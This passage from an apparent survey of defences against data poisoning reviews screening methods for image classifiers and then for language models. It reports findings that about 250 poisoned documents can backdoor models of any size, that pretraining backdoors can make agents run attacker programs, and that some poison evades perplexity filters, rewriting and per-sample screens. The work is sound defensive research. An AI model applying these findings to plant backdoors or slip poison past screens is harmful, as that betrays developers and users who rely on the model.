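META-SIFT is also the name of a method that selects trusted samples automatically. Zeng and colleagues start from the observation that a network trained only on clean data should predict the labels of poisoned samples badly. They therefore look for the division of the dataset in which a network trained on one part, B, has the highest loss on the rest:

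maximise over B the sum of L(θ(B), z) over all samples z outside B

Here θ(B) is the network trained on B, and L is its loss on a sample. B must contain most of the dataset, with the same number of samples from each class, so the method assumes that poisoned samples are a minority.

Trying every possible B would mean training a network for each one. META-SIFT instead gives every sample a weight between 0 and 1, which a small second network calculates from the sample's loss, and briefly trains both networks together. It repeats this with several pairs of networks, randomly crops, rotates and blurs the images before calculating their weights, and averages the weights. The samples with the highest average weight in each class become the trusted set.

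On CIFAR-10, the method selected 1,000 images with no poisoned images among them in each of twelve poisoning attacks, some of which were not backdoor attacks. Five simpler scoring rules gave mixed results, and some selected more poisoned images than a random choice would have. With the selected images as its trusted set, the frequency detector found 88.5% of the poisoned samples in a simple patch attack, compared with 89.3% with a truly clean set. The researchers also altered the poisoned images specifically to gain higher weights, and the method still selected 1,000 clean images.

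The method works because it can be very selective. On the GTSRB traffic-sign dataset, poisoned images from the Narcissus attack began to appear after the method had selected only about 5% of the data. It is much less useful for finding the poisoned images. When Han and colleagues removed the 1,000 images with the lowest weights, they caught at most 105 of the 500 poisoned ones.

Zeng and colleagues suspect that their method tends to select images whose content is especially consistent, which may not suit every screen. SCR, for example, needs trusted samples that cover the variety of a class, and 30 very typical birds might leave many unusual but clean birds unexplained.

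### When many classes are targets

Even with trusted samples, screening still requires comparing classes, which assumes that most classes are clean. Suppose more classes in the earlier example become targets, and their shift strengths, each 0.60, replace the highest clean values.

| Target classes out of ten | Median | MAD | Z of each target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.235 | 0.015 | 24 |
| 3 | 0.235 | 0.020 | 18 |
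| 4 | 0.235 | 0.030 | 12 |
| 5 | 0.415 | 0.185 | 1 |

With five target classes, the median lies halfway between the clean and the poisoned classes, and no class exceeds the threshold of 10. *AEVA* (2021), which applies the same kind of comparison to trained models, reports that its measure drops significantly once 30% or more of the labels are targets.

Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, planted seven backdoors in CIFAR-10 at once, each with its own trigger and its own target among the ten classes. Clean accuracy fell only slightly. They argue that simultaneous poisoning could happen without coordination, because several attackers can contribute to the same web-scale dataset.

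One partial remedy is to exclude suspected backdoors when measuring the normal spread, though the detector must first pick the right ones. *UMD* (2023), a detector for trained classifiers, selects the pairs of source and target classes that look most like backdoors, then computes the MAD from the remaining pairs. In the example with five targets, the other five classes have a median of 0.22 and a MAD of 0.01, which would give each target a Z of 38. Working with pairs also helps because an all-to-all attack on ten classes affects only 10 of the 90 pairs.

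BaDLoss, a method from Alex and colleagues, adds 250 trusted samples to the training set and records every sample's loss over 30 epochs. Without comparing classes, it then measures how far each sample's loss curve lies from the 50 most similar curves among the trusted samples. Unlike Anti-Backdoor Learning, it does not assume that networks learn poisoned samples faster. In their experiments, networks learned some triggers faster than ordinary content and others more slowly, and for one trigger the order reversed as the poisoning rate rose.

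With all seven attacks present, BaDLoss reduced the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 to 8.0%, compared with an average of 64.5% for the other defences tested. However, it always discards the 40% of samples with the most unusual loss curves. About 8% of the dataset was poisoned, so at least 16,000 of the 20,000 discarded images were clean. In tests with one attack at a time, average clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.1%. The researchers warn that rare classes may be affected most, because a network's loss is also irregular on samples it seldom sees.

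## Guarantees that hold when the attack must be effective

The evidence for the screens described so far is mainly experimental, and experiments cannot show how well a screen will work against a new attack. The theorem of Pichler and colleagues rules out a guarantee that holds against every attack, but it also covers attacks that may plant no working backdoor. Four works try to prove that a successful attack leaves a trace a defender can find. They define success differently, and their results depend heavily on the definition.

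### A training set that contradicts itself

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) considers a classifier with two classes, say "airplane" and "bird". The attacker applies a patch to randomly chosen airplanes and adds them to the training set labeled as birds. A patch is any change to an image that keeps its true class the same. The defender picks, from a fixed family of classifiers, one that makes the fewest errors on the training set.

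Whether the attack can succeed depends on the classifier family's memorization capacity, which is the number of separate groups of inputs, all absent from clean data, that its classifiers can label in every possible combination while still labelling clean data correctly. A backdoor attack exists if and only if the capacity for patched inputs is at least one. Linear classifiers in d dimensions, trained on data that occupies only s of them, have a capacity of at least d − s when the attacker can add any pattern. The number of poisoned samples the attacker needs does not grow with the amount of clean data, so the poisoning rate can be tiny.

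Ordinary training hides such an attack because a single classifier can fit both the clean and the poisoned samples. Adversarial training makes this harder. It trains a classifier to give the right label for each sample and for every permitted alteration of that sample. The quantity it minimises is the robust loss:

L(h, S) = share of samples (x, y) in S for which h(patch(x)) ≠ y for at least one permitted patch

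Suppose the faint pattern from the running example is a permitted patch. To reach zero robust loss, the classifier must label the clean airplanes "airplane" even after the defender adds the pattern to them. It must also label the poisoned airplanes "bird", although they are airplanes with the same pattern. No classifier can do both, so the robust loss cannot reach zero. Zero loss is possible on a clean set because no patch changes the true class.

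The resulting procedure is simple. The defender minimises the robust loss, keeps the classifier if the loss is at most 2ε, and otherwise rejects the training set as corrupted. Manoj and Blum prove that, with high probability, this defeats the attacker one way or the other. The number of clean samples it needs is of the order of

(V + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where δ is the permitted probability of failure and V is the VC dimension of the robust loss, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is.

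A small attack can pass the test, but then it does little harm. In the running example, a classifier that ignores the pattern misclassifies the 500 poisoned images, so its robust loss is about 1%. A classifier that follows the pattern gets those 500 right but fails on the 5,000 clean airplanes once the pattern is added. Minimising the robust loss therefore favours the classifier without the backdoor.

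For linear classifiers, there is a similar result that does not require a search over patches. Let the labels be −1 for airplanes and +1 for birds, and let γ be the largest possible distance between the clean samples and a boundary that separates them. The defender looks for weights w with ‖w‖ ≤ 1/γ and y(w · x) ≥ 1 for every training sample. If w fitted all the data, including enough poisoned samples, there would be some airplane x for which it fitted both x and its patched version x + v:

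w · x ≤ −1 and w · (x + v) ≥ 1, so w · v ≥ 2 and ‖v‖ ≥ 2γ

If the attacker's patches are no longer than γ, this is impossible, and the failure to fit the data reveals the attack.

Manoj and Blum tried adversarial training on MNIST with varying shares of poisoned data. The robust loss on the training set rose with the poisoned share, and classifiers with a low robust loss on the training set also had a low robust loss on test data.

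They also show that cleansing and robust learning are nearly the same problem. Cleansing here means removing enough poison for adversarial training on the remaining data to produce a robust classifier. A filter can make robust learning possible in this way when up to a third of the data is poisoned, provided it keeps almost all the clean samples. Conversely, a classifier that no patch can fool will classify a poisoned airplane as an airplane, which shows that the label "bird" is false. The proof in this direction covers sets with up to a sixth of the data poisoned, and it requires a learning algorithm that tolerates twice that share. A defender therefore can't avoid the cleansing problem by finding a better training algorithm, since any algorithm that learned robustly from poisoned data would also provide a way to clean it.

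The most doubtful premise is that the defender knows which patches the attacker may use. A defender who prepares only for faint patterns has no guarantee against a tennis ball. Permitting every alteration does not solve this, since some alterations would turn an airplane into a bird. The theory does not cover clean-label attacks, because correct labels create no contradiction. Manoj and Blum add that their result does not automatically cover deep networks, because the VC dimension cannot explain how well these networks perform on new data. If a network's robust loss on clean photographs is already well above 1%, the defender will hardly notice the contribution of 500 poisoned ones.

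### The trigger as the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues do without a list of patches. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, and they measure strength by how much one more sample with the feature changes the model. Their definitions are:

- A feature φ is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as containing a red square.
- Its support is the set of training samples that have the property.
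- Its output g(k) is the model's average output on a sample with the feature when exactly k other samples with the feature are in the training set. The output in question is the margin, which measures how clearly the model favours the sample's label.
- Its strength is s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

Let p be the number of poisoned samples and α the share of the data on which each model is trained. The assumption is that, for some η > 0,

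s_trigger(αp) ≥ η + s_φ(αp)

for every other feature φ with a support of size p.

The argument for this assumes that the attack works, so g(p) is high. Without poisoned samples, the model should do badly on inputs with the trigger, so g(0) is low, and g must rise steeply somewhere between 0 and p. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the attacker's samples rather than the ones with that feature. But the argument has a gap, because the steep rise may not occur at αp.

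To measure strength, the researchers pasted a small red square into 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabelled them. They then trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. Each half contained about 250 of the 500 altered images, but the exact number varied by chance, so they could group the models by it and compare their average margins. The margin rose steadily with the number of altered images for images with the square and stayed the same for the others.

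A defender who does not know the trigger cannot group the models in this way. The method therefore uses the same models to estimate a weight w(z, i) for every pair of samples, such that

average output on z after training on S′ ≈ sum of w(z, i) over all i in S′

Each weight measures how much including sample i in training raises the model's output on sample z. A feature's strength is roughly the average weight of the samples that contain it on one another, minus the average weight of all other samples on them. Poisoned samples should stand out because each one helps the model learn the trigger that the others contain. Finding the poison then means searching for the group of p samples with the largest value of this difference.

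Khaddaj and colleagues prove that this group consists of exactly the poisoned samples if

η > 2pC · √ε · n^(1/4)

where n is the size of the dataset, ε bounds the average squared error of the linear approximation, and C is a constant. With 750 poisoned images out of 50,000, η has to exceed about 22,000 · C√ε, so the approximation must be extremely accurate. The defender also doesn't know p, and the exact search is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Even a simplified version took a commercial solver several days. The practical algorithm is an approximation that the proof does not cover:

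1. Estimate the weights from the 100,000 models.
2. For each of several group sizes k, start with a random group of k samples.
3. Make the swap between a member and a non-member that improves the group most, and repeat until no swap helps. Do this from 1,000 random starts for each size.
4. Score every sample by how often it ends up in a final group, dividing the count for each size by k.
5. Remove the 10% of samples with the highest scores and retrain.

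The tests covered four dirty-label and four clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, with 1.5% to 10% of the data poisoned. Before cleansing, the networks correctly classified between 11% and 76% of test images with the trigger. Afterwards they correctly classified 83% to 85%, within one percentage point of their accuracy on ordinary images. Cleansing lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 86–87% to 83–85%. Inverse Self-Paced Learning, a screen based on the assumption that poisoned samples do not help a model classify clean ones, matched these results in six of the eight attacks, with a smaller loss of accuracy. In one clean-label attack, however, it left accuracy on triggered images at 71%. SPECTRE changed almost nothing in the first dirty-label attack.

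The gap in the argument showed up in one of the dirty-label attacks, with 5% of the data poisoned. Each random half contained about 1,250 poisoned images, so many that adding one more made no difference. The trigger's strength was therefore essentially zero, and ranking samples by it hardly separated poisoned from clean. The researchers fixed this by training each model on 30% of the data instead of half. They could diagnose the problem because they knew which samples were poisoned, but a defender wouldn't know this and would have no obvious reason to change the share. The algorithm would also remove a tenth of an unpoisoned set, because that set has a strongest feature too.

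### Comparing a source with its clean past

The Conformal Separability Test of Esfandiari and colleagues addresses the narrower problem of whether someone has poisoned a once-clean data source. It compares a model trained on a clean dataset D with one trained on the suspect dataset P.

The comparison uses conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible labels for an input instead of a single label. The p-value of label y for input x is roughly the share of reference samples that fit their own labels no better than x fits y. The prediction set contains every label whose p-value exceeds a threshold ε. If the samples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε.

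For each input the test computes

p∩(x) = the largest value of min(p_D(x, y), p_P(x, y)) over all labels y

If p∩(x) is at most ε, the two prediction sets have no label in common, and the test flags x. For two independent clean datasets, this happens with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)², or 9.75% when ε is 0.05. Two versions of one source would overlap and so not be independent, but the probability would still be at most 2ε, or 10%, because at least one of the two prediction sets must miss the true label.

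The researchers define the attack as effective on an airplane image with the trigger if some threshold r meets two conditions. In the clean model, the p-value of "bird" is below both r and the p-value of "airplane". In the poisoned model, "bird" is the only label with a p-value above r. At threshold r, the poisoned model's prediction set then contains only "bird", while the clean model's set does not contain "bird". The two sets share no labels, so an effective attack produces a disagreement that would be rare between clean datasets.

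The proof is short because the definition of an effective attack already requires the disagreement that the test measures. A backdoor can work in the ordinary sense without meeting this definition, for instance if the poisoned model ranks "bird" first but gives "airplane" about the same probability.

Esfandiari and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB with a pasted patch as the trigger. They used 500 clean and 500 triggered images that neither model had seen in training. The table gives their results for a threshold of 0.1.

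| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Triggered images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 97.6% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| GTSRB | 0.01% | 87.8% | 27.1% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.1% | 99.6% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| GTSRB | 1% | 99.98% | 1.4% | 0.0% |

On GTSRB with 1% of the data poisoned, lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the share of missed images from 1.4% to 14.3%. Witches' Brew, a triggerless attack, succeeded in 35 of 100 trials, and the test missed 9% of the attacked images and flagged 3% of the clean ones.

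These are error rates for single images, not false alarm rates for whole sources. The poisoning rates are also hard to compare with those in other work, because the experimenters chose new images to poison in every epoch. At a rate of 0.01%, they poisoned five CIFAR-10 images per epoch, but up to 1,000 different images over 200 epochs. The clean reference was the entire unpoisoned training set, which a defender could train on instead. The researchers acknowledge that it is an open question how little clean data would be enough.

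### Predictions that noise does not change

Many screens compare classes or look for groups within them, which is difficult when some classes are much larger than others. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *RPP* that this imbalance also helps the attacker. In an extremely imbalanced version of MNIST, attacks that relabelled samples from small classes as the largest class succeeded more than 95% of the time with only 0.3% of the data poisoned.

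Their screen, Randomized Probability Perturbation or RPP, examines each sample separately. Like PSBD, it relies on the predictions for poisoned samples being unusually stable, but it disturbs the image instead of the network. If p(x) is the list of class probabilities for image x, its score is

ΔP(x) = average over random noise e of the largest change in any class probability between p(x) and p(x + e)

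1. Train a preliminary model on the suspect data.
2. Compute the scores of n trusted clean samples, normally 100, using three noisy copies of each.
3. Take the score in position α(n + 1), rounded up, counting from the lowest. For α = 0.05 this is the sixth lowest.
4. Flag every training sample with a score at or below this threshold.

Lin and colleagues describe the method as certified, and there are two separate claims behind this. One is a limit on false positives. A clean sample from the same distribution as the trusted ones is equally likely to take any position among their scores, so its chance of being among the lowest six is 6/101, or 5.9%. In general,

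probability of flagging a clean sample ≤ α + 1/(n + 1)

This rate is an average over possible sets of trusted samples. Under the proof's distribution, the rate for a particular set of 100 typically differs from the average by about two percentage points.

On held-out clean CIFAR-10 images, the false positive rate was between 4.0% and 5.5%. But when the researchers screened CIFAR-10 for a patch attack, it ranged from 5.9% to 29.6%, depending on the imbalance. The limit applies only if the trusted samples have the same distribution of scores as the clean samples under inspection. This condition may fail because the preliminary model was trained on the inspected samples and may therefore give more stable predictions for them. The mix of classes also seems to matter, since the range was 3.0% to 12.4% when the trusted samples had the same class proportions as the training set.

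The other claim concerns the poisoned samples themselves. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the target class for an image with trigger v, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. Let ζ be an upper bound on the poisoned image's score, which the method sets to the detection threshold. Finally, let p̄ be an upper bound on the chance that the model assigns a noisy copy of the image without the trigger to the target class. According to the theorem, RPP is certain to detect the poisoned image if

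‖v‖ ≥ σ · [Φ⁻¹(q − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(p̄)]

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

However, the proof establishes the converse. It starts from the fact that a small trigger barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies around an image. If noisy airplanes rarely become "bird", then noisy airplanes with a small trigger rarely do either, so the prediction "bird" is unstable and the score is high:

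ΔP(x + v) ≥ q − Φ(Φ⁻¹(p̄) + ‖v‖/σ)

The proof then assumes that the score is at most ζ and concludes that the trigger must be at least as large as the theorem requires. This shows that RPP misses smaller triggers but leaves open whether it catches larger ones. Suppose q is 0.99, ζ is 0.5, p̄ is 0.1 and σ is 1. A trigger smaller than about 1.26 then gives a score above 0.5, so RPP does not flag the image. For a trigger of size 3, the inequality only guarantees a score of at least 0.03, so the score could be 0.6 and RPP would miss that image as well. Only the certificate's limit on false positives is therefore proven. A defender facing an unknown attack also could not check the detection condition, because it depends on the trigger's size and the target class.

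The evidence that RPP finds poisoned samples is therefore experimental. The table shows the average share of poisoned samples that RPP found across ten attacks on CIFAR-10. The attacker targeted the one large class, and the other classes were equally small.

| Screen | Equal classes | Largest class 100 times the others | 200 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPP | 95% | 71% | 59% |
| IBD-PSC | 91% | 63% | 43% |
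| Confusion Training | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| Trigger reconstruction | 74% | 12% | 7% |
| Activation Clustering | 66% | 15% | 0.1% |

RPP declined more slowly than the others, but it flagged an average of 9% of the clean samples when the classes were equal in size and 13% at both levels of imbalance. With 0.3% of the data poisoned, flagging only the theoretical limit of 6% of clean samples would still mean discarding about twenty of them for every poisoned sample in the set. Lin and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the method and used a weaker trigger in 10% of the data. RPP found 99.7% of those samples when the classes were equal in size and 46.5% at the highest imbalance.

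### Answers and costs

The four methods differ in which of the three questions they address, and their computing requirements differ enormously. None has a guarantee for target-class inference.

| Method | Is the set poisoned? | Which class is the target? | Which samples are poisoned? | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Yes, or it returns a robust classifier | No | No, though a robust classifier can expose false labels | One adversarial training, which may be intractable |
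| Strongest feature | No | No | Yes | 100,000 trainings and a long search |
| Conformal Separability Test | In theory, but the experiments judged single images | Only indirectly | Yes, given a clean reference | Two trainings |
| RPP | No | No | Yes | One training and three noisy copies per sample |

For CIFAR-10 with equally sized classes, RPP took just under ten minutes to train on one A100 graphics processor. At the reported speed, scoring all 50,000 images would take another 14 minutes. The strongest-feature method uses 100,000 models, and if each took only one minute to train, training them all on a single processor would take 69 days.

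The Conformal Separability Test gives the most direct hint about the target class. When an attack meets the test's definition of effectiveness, the poisoned model's prediction set for a triggered image contains only the target label, so the defender could look for the label that recurs among the flagged images. The experiments did not test this.

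## Screening the training data of language models

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Developers first pretrain it on a very large amount of text, mostly from the public web, and then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good responses. An attacker can poison the data used in either stage. The attacker can choose almost any behaviour as the target, such as producing gibberish, adding a link to every answer or running a command on the user's computer, whereas the target in an image classifier is a label from a fixed list. For free text, the attack success rate is therefore the share of prompts containing the trigger that lead to the attacker's chosen behaviour.

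Many image screens, including SCAn, AGPD, SCR and the 2020 trigger-reconstruction screen, find the target class by comparing it with the other classes. They can't do this with free-text responses, which have no classes, though they still can with a dataset such as film reviews labelled positive or negative. Treating the whole dataset as one class is a poor substitute, because recipes, poems and computer code differ from each other far more than a poisoned response has to differ from a clean one. Looking for false labels doesn't help much either, since most prompts have many acceptable responses and an odd one may be harmless.

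The amount of data is another obstacle. A defender can train an inspection model on a few thousand fine-tuning samples, but doing the same for pretraining data would mean pretraining a language model just to examine the text.

### How many poisoned documents are enough?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the pretraining data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a certain share, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be more than a hundred thousand documents. The team pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on more text, at about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount that makes best use of a given computing budget. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after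 the trigger.

With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every model size. With 100, it did not work. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, and their share of the training data falls as the models grow:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
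| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained a model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, and the number of poisoned samples largely determined the backdoor's success rate, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. This fits Lelle's adapter experiment, in which adding a few poisoned samples produced a reliable backdoor where there had been none.

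The rule has limits, since the amount of clean data also matters in a fine-tuning attack described in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026). The backdoor made models answer "Michael" in German. With 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones were enough to backdoor Qwen3-8B, but 400 were not. With 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the backdoor worked at most 4% of the time. Clean data can therefore help an attack, perhaps by teaching the model when not to switch languages. But in other runs with 500 poisoned examples, adding ever more clean data weakened the backdoor again.

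Souly and colleagues also tested only simple behaviours, and they did not check whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained the models on clean data to operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor still made the finished agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

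The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. This measure gives much higher figures than a single try would, but it suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

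When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the tokens, the rare trigger still worked on 1.4% of the prompts. This was a single run, and a run with twenty times as much poison gave 0.8%, so both results show only that a weak backdoor survived. Teaching a model to run commands on a trigger seems to take far more poison than teaching it to produce gibberish, although the two studies measure success too differently for an exact comparison.

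The success rate also rose with model size. With the file-path trigger, it was 13.1% for the model with 600 million parameters, 51.9% for the one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for the largest. The trend was the same for Lelle's adapters, which is a problem for a defender who hopes to save money by using a small inspection model.

### What a fixed count means for a screen

The largest corpus used by Souly and colleagues would contain about 155 million clean documents if these were as long as the poisoned ones. A screen with a false positive rate of 0.1% would then flag 155,000 clean documents, or 620 for every poisoned one. That may be acceptable for cleansing, since the developer could do without a thousandth of the corpus. But nobody could check the flagged documents by hand or tell from their number whether the corpus is poisoned.

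Statistical evidence also gets weaker as the corpus grows. Suppose the trigger is a phrase that one clean document in a thousand contains by chance. The smallest corpus would have about 7,100 such documents, with a standard deviation of about 85, so 250 more would be a noticeable excess. The largest corpus would have about 155,000, with a standard deviation of about 390, so an excess of 250 would be indistinguishable from chance variation even if the defender knew the phrase. An attacker would probably need more than 250 documents for such a common phrase, because the clean ones train the model to treat it normally. A string that never occurs in ordinary text would stand out in a corpus of any size, but only if the defender thought to look for it.

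The count also determines how many poisoned documents a screen may miss. In the gibberish experiments, 100 documents were too few to plant the backdoor, so a screen would need a true positive rate of 60% against an attacker who adds 250 documents and 99% against one who adds 10,000. Hu and colleagues therefore argue that filters need to catch nearly all the poison. Their own poisoning rate of 0.1% came to about 500,000 documents, so a filter that caught 99% would leave 5,000, twice as many as in the run where a weak backdoor survived.

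### Scoring samples by their gradients

Fine-tuning data is easier to screen. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a screen that scores each sample separately, without training an inspection model on the suspect data. It uses the language model that the developer is about to fine-tune and measures how training on a sample would change the model's output layer, the matrix W that converts features into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

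1. For each sample, compute the gradient G of the loss with respect to W.
2. Keep one eighth of the rows and one eighth of the columns of G, to save computation.
3. Find the 16 largest singular values σ₁, …, σ₁₆ of the reduced matrix. They measure how much of the change lies in each of its main directions.
4. Divide each value by their sum to get shares p₁, …, p₁₆, and compute the spectral entropy

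H = −(Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 16

5. Choose a threshold from the scores of the whole dataset, and remove every sample that scores above it.

The entropy is 0 if the whole change lies in one direction and 1 if it is spread evenly over all 16. For example, with four singular values instead of 16, values of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 0.51, because the first direction dominates. Values of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give 0.92.

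To set the threshold, GradSentry fits a smooth curve to the distribution of scores. If the curve has two clear peaks, one at low scores and one at high scores, the threshold is the score at the lowest point between them. Otherwise, the threshold is 0.7.

Zhao and colleagues expect clean samples to have low entropy because they mostly reinforce what the model already does. A poisoned sample has to teach the task and the link between trigger and response, which should spread the change over more directions. The formula for the gradient suggests a simpler reason as well:

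G = Σ (qₜ − yₜ)hₜᵀ

The sum runs over the tokens t that the model has to predict, qₜ is the list of predicted probabilities, yₜ marks the correct token, and hₜ contains the features at that point. Each token adds at most one direction. If the loss covers only the response, a one-word answer has an entropy of about 0 whatever its content, and a longer answer can have a higher entropy. The tests used question-answering datasets, where answers tend to be short, and every attack added the same sentence fragment inviting the user to click a malicious link. Some of the difference in entropy may therefore come from the added length of the poisoned answers.

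In these tests, GradSentry found every poisoned sample in all 16 combinations of four datasets and four attacks when 10% of the data was poisoned, and no backdoor worked after fine-tuning. It also found all the poisoned samples at every poisoning rate from 1% to 90%. Two screens that cluster the samples did much worse once more than half of the data was poisoned, as Activation Clustering does with images. Scoring took 20 to 50 milliseconds per sample with a 7-billion-parameter model.

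False positives depended on the dataset. The usual summary measure in this literature is the F1 score, which combines the true positive rate r with the precision P, the share of flagged samples that really are poisoned:

F1 = 2Pr / (P + r)

F1 was above 97% on three of the datasets but only between 70% and 73% on the fourth, WebQA, where more than 40% of the flagged samples were clean. When Zhao and colleagues ran GradSentry on unpoisoned data, it removed less than 1% of three datasets but 10.6% of WebQA. So if GradSentry flags a tenth of a dataset, a defender can't conclude that the dataset is poisoned.

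The fallback threshold of 0.7 is a weak point, because the best threshold varied from about 0.70 for some language models to about 0.80 for others. When little or none of the data is poisoned, the scores may have only one peak, and the fallback would then remove too many clean samples if the model gives clean samples high scores. The choice of layer matters even more. When the automatic threshold was computed from some of the middle layers, it gave an F1 of 18.2%, the same as flagging every sample when 10% are poisoned.

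Zhao and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack designed to make poisoned samples look more like clean ones, and GradSentry still found all of them. They left for later work a stronger test in which the attacker searches directly for poisoned text with low entropy. They have not tested GradSentry on pretraining data. At 20 milliseconds each, scoring 155 million documents would take 36 days on one processor. Web documents are usually longer than questions and answers, so they would probably take more time, but a large developer could easily divide the work among many processors. It is less clear that entropy would separate poisoned documents from clean ones in such varied text.

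### Looking for responses that resemble each other

*Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces RFTC, a method that tries to detect poisoned samples by examining only the responses. It assumes that the attacker wants the same output each time, so poisoned responses should share wording that clean ones lack.

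1. Have a small reference model answer every prompt in the dataset.
2. Split each response in the dataset into short sentences. For each sentence, compute the share of its two-word sequences that also occur in the reference answer.
3. Mark the response as suspicious if its lowest-scoring sentence falls below a cutoff.
4. Describe every suspicious response by the words it contains, giving more weight to words that are rare in the other responses.
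5. Divide the suspicious responses into clusters with k-means. Keep the cluster whose members lie furthest from its centre on average, and remove the others.

The second step examines each sentence separately because a short malicious addition would hardly change the score of a long response. The third step may flag many clean responses, since the small model often translates or answers badly. The last step is meant to clear these responses, as they have little in common and form a loose cluster, while poisoned ones form tight clusters.

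On two sets of Chinese–English translations, with 1% to 5% of the samples poisoned, RFTC found between 96.2% and 99.8% of the poisoned samples, and its false positive rate rounded to 0.0%. The attacks never worked on models fine-tuned on the cleaned data. ONION, an older filter that looks for unusual words in the prompts, found all the poisoned samples when the trigger was a rare word, but it also flagged more than three quarters of the clean ones.

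Translation suits RFTC because a sentence has a limited number of reasonable translations. If the prompt asks for a story, even an excellent reference answer will share few two-word sequences with the response in the dataset, so almost every story would look suspicious. The reference model must also be free of the same backdoor. RFTC keeps only one cluster, so if it divides the suspicious part of an unpoisoned dataset into two or more clusters, it will discard clean responses.

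In the tests of both RFTC and GradSentry, the attacker's repeated output plays roughly the same role as the target class in image classification. Neither set of tests shows what happens when every poisoned response is different.

### Filters that missed the poison

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested general text filters on the kind of data that users contribute to a developer. They mixed 100 poisoned samples with 5,040 clean ones and tried three anomaly detectors on the prompts, the responses and both together. They also asked a language model to judge the quality of each sample. Five of these ten set-ups found no poisoned samples, and four had an F1 of 0.14 or less. The best had an F1 of 0.378. It found only 39% of the poisoned samples, but 37% of the samples it flagged were poisoned, far above the 2% expected by chance. The detectors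 had the advantage of a cutoff based on the true poisoning rate.

The attack was meant to make the model reveal other users' training data and had no fixed malicious output, and the filters were not designed to find backdoors. The result is therefore a warning about general quality checks more than about screens like GradSentry.

In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested two common ideas about poisoned text. One is that it reads strangely, so a language model predicts it poorly and gives it a high perplexity. The other is that it is hard to learn, so its loss stays high during training. In their three datasets, the poisoned samples scored lower than the clean ones on both measures. For tweets, the median perplexity was 59 for poisoned samples and 233 for clean ones. With a false positive rate of at most 5%, the perplexity filter found 2.8% of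 the poisoned samples in one dataset and none in the other two.

The results for loss were even more lopsided. The probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample had a higher loss than a randomly chosen clean one was 0.029 in one dataset and 0.000 in the others. A probability of 0.5 would mean that loss was useless for telling them apart. Removing the samples with the lowest loss would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, as Anti-Backdoor Learning does with images, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that filtering in the opposite direction may help. But a defender who does not know the attack cannot be sure which direction to choose, and filtering in both discards more clean data.

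A defender can also have another language model rewrite the data to try to destroy the trigger. In the same experiments, rewriting removed every rare-word trigger. When the trigger was a topic, however, it survived in more than 99% of the samples, and the backdoor still worked at least 99.6% of the time.

### Poison that no single sample reveals

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) poses the most serious challenge to data screening. Its datasets contain short, ordinary answers to ordinary questions, such as what a Celsius temperature is in Fahrenheit. A model fine-tuned on one of these datasets becomes biased in favour of a particular target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and often names it when asked for its favourite president or country.

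The study tested eleven defences on the data, including a control that removed 10% of the samples at random. Some defences used information that no real defender would have. One was a language model given the target and an explanation of how the attack worked, and another was a classifier trained on examples of the poison. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after fine-tuning on the defended data. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

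| Defence | Reagan | United Kingdom | Catholicism | Stalin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 78% | 36% | 66% | 59% |
| Word frequencies compared with clean data | 84% | 34% | 68% | 57% |
| Language model that knows the attack | 68% | 32% | 46% | 55% |
| Rewriting every answer | 24% | 52% | 32% | 22% |
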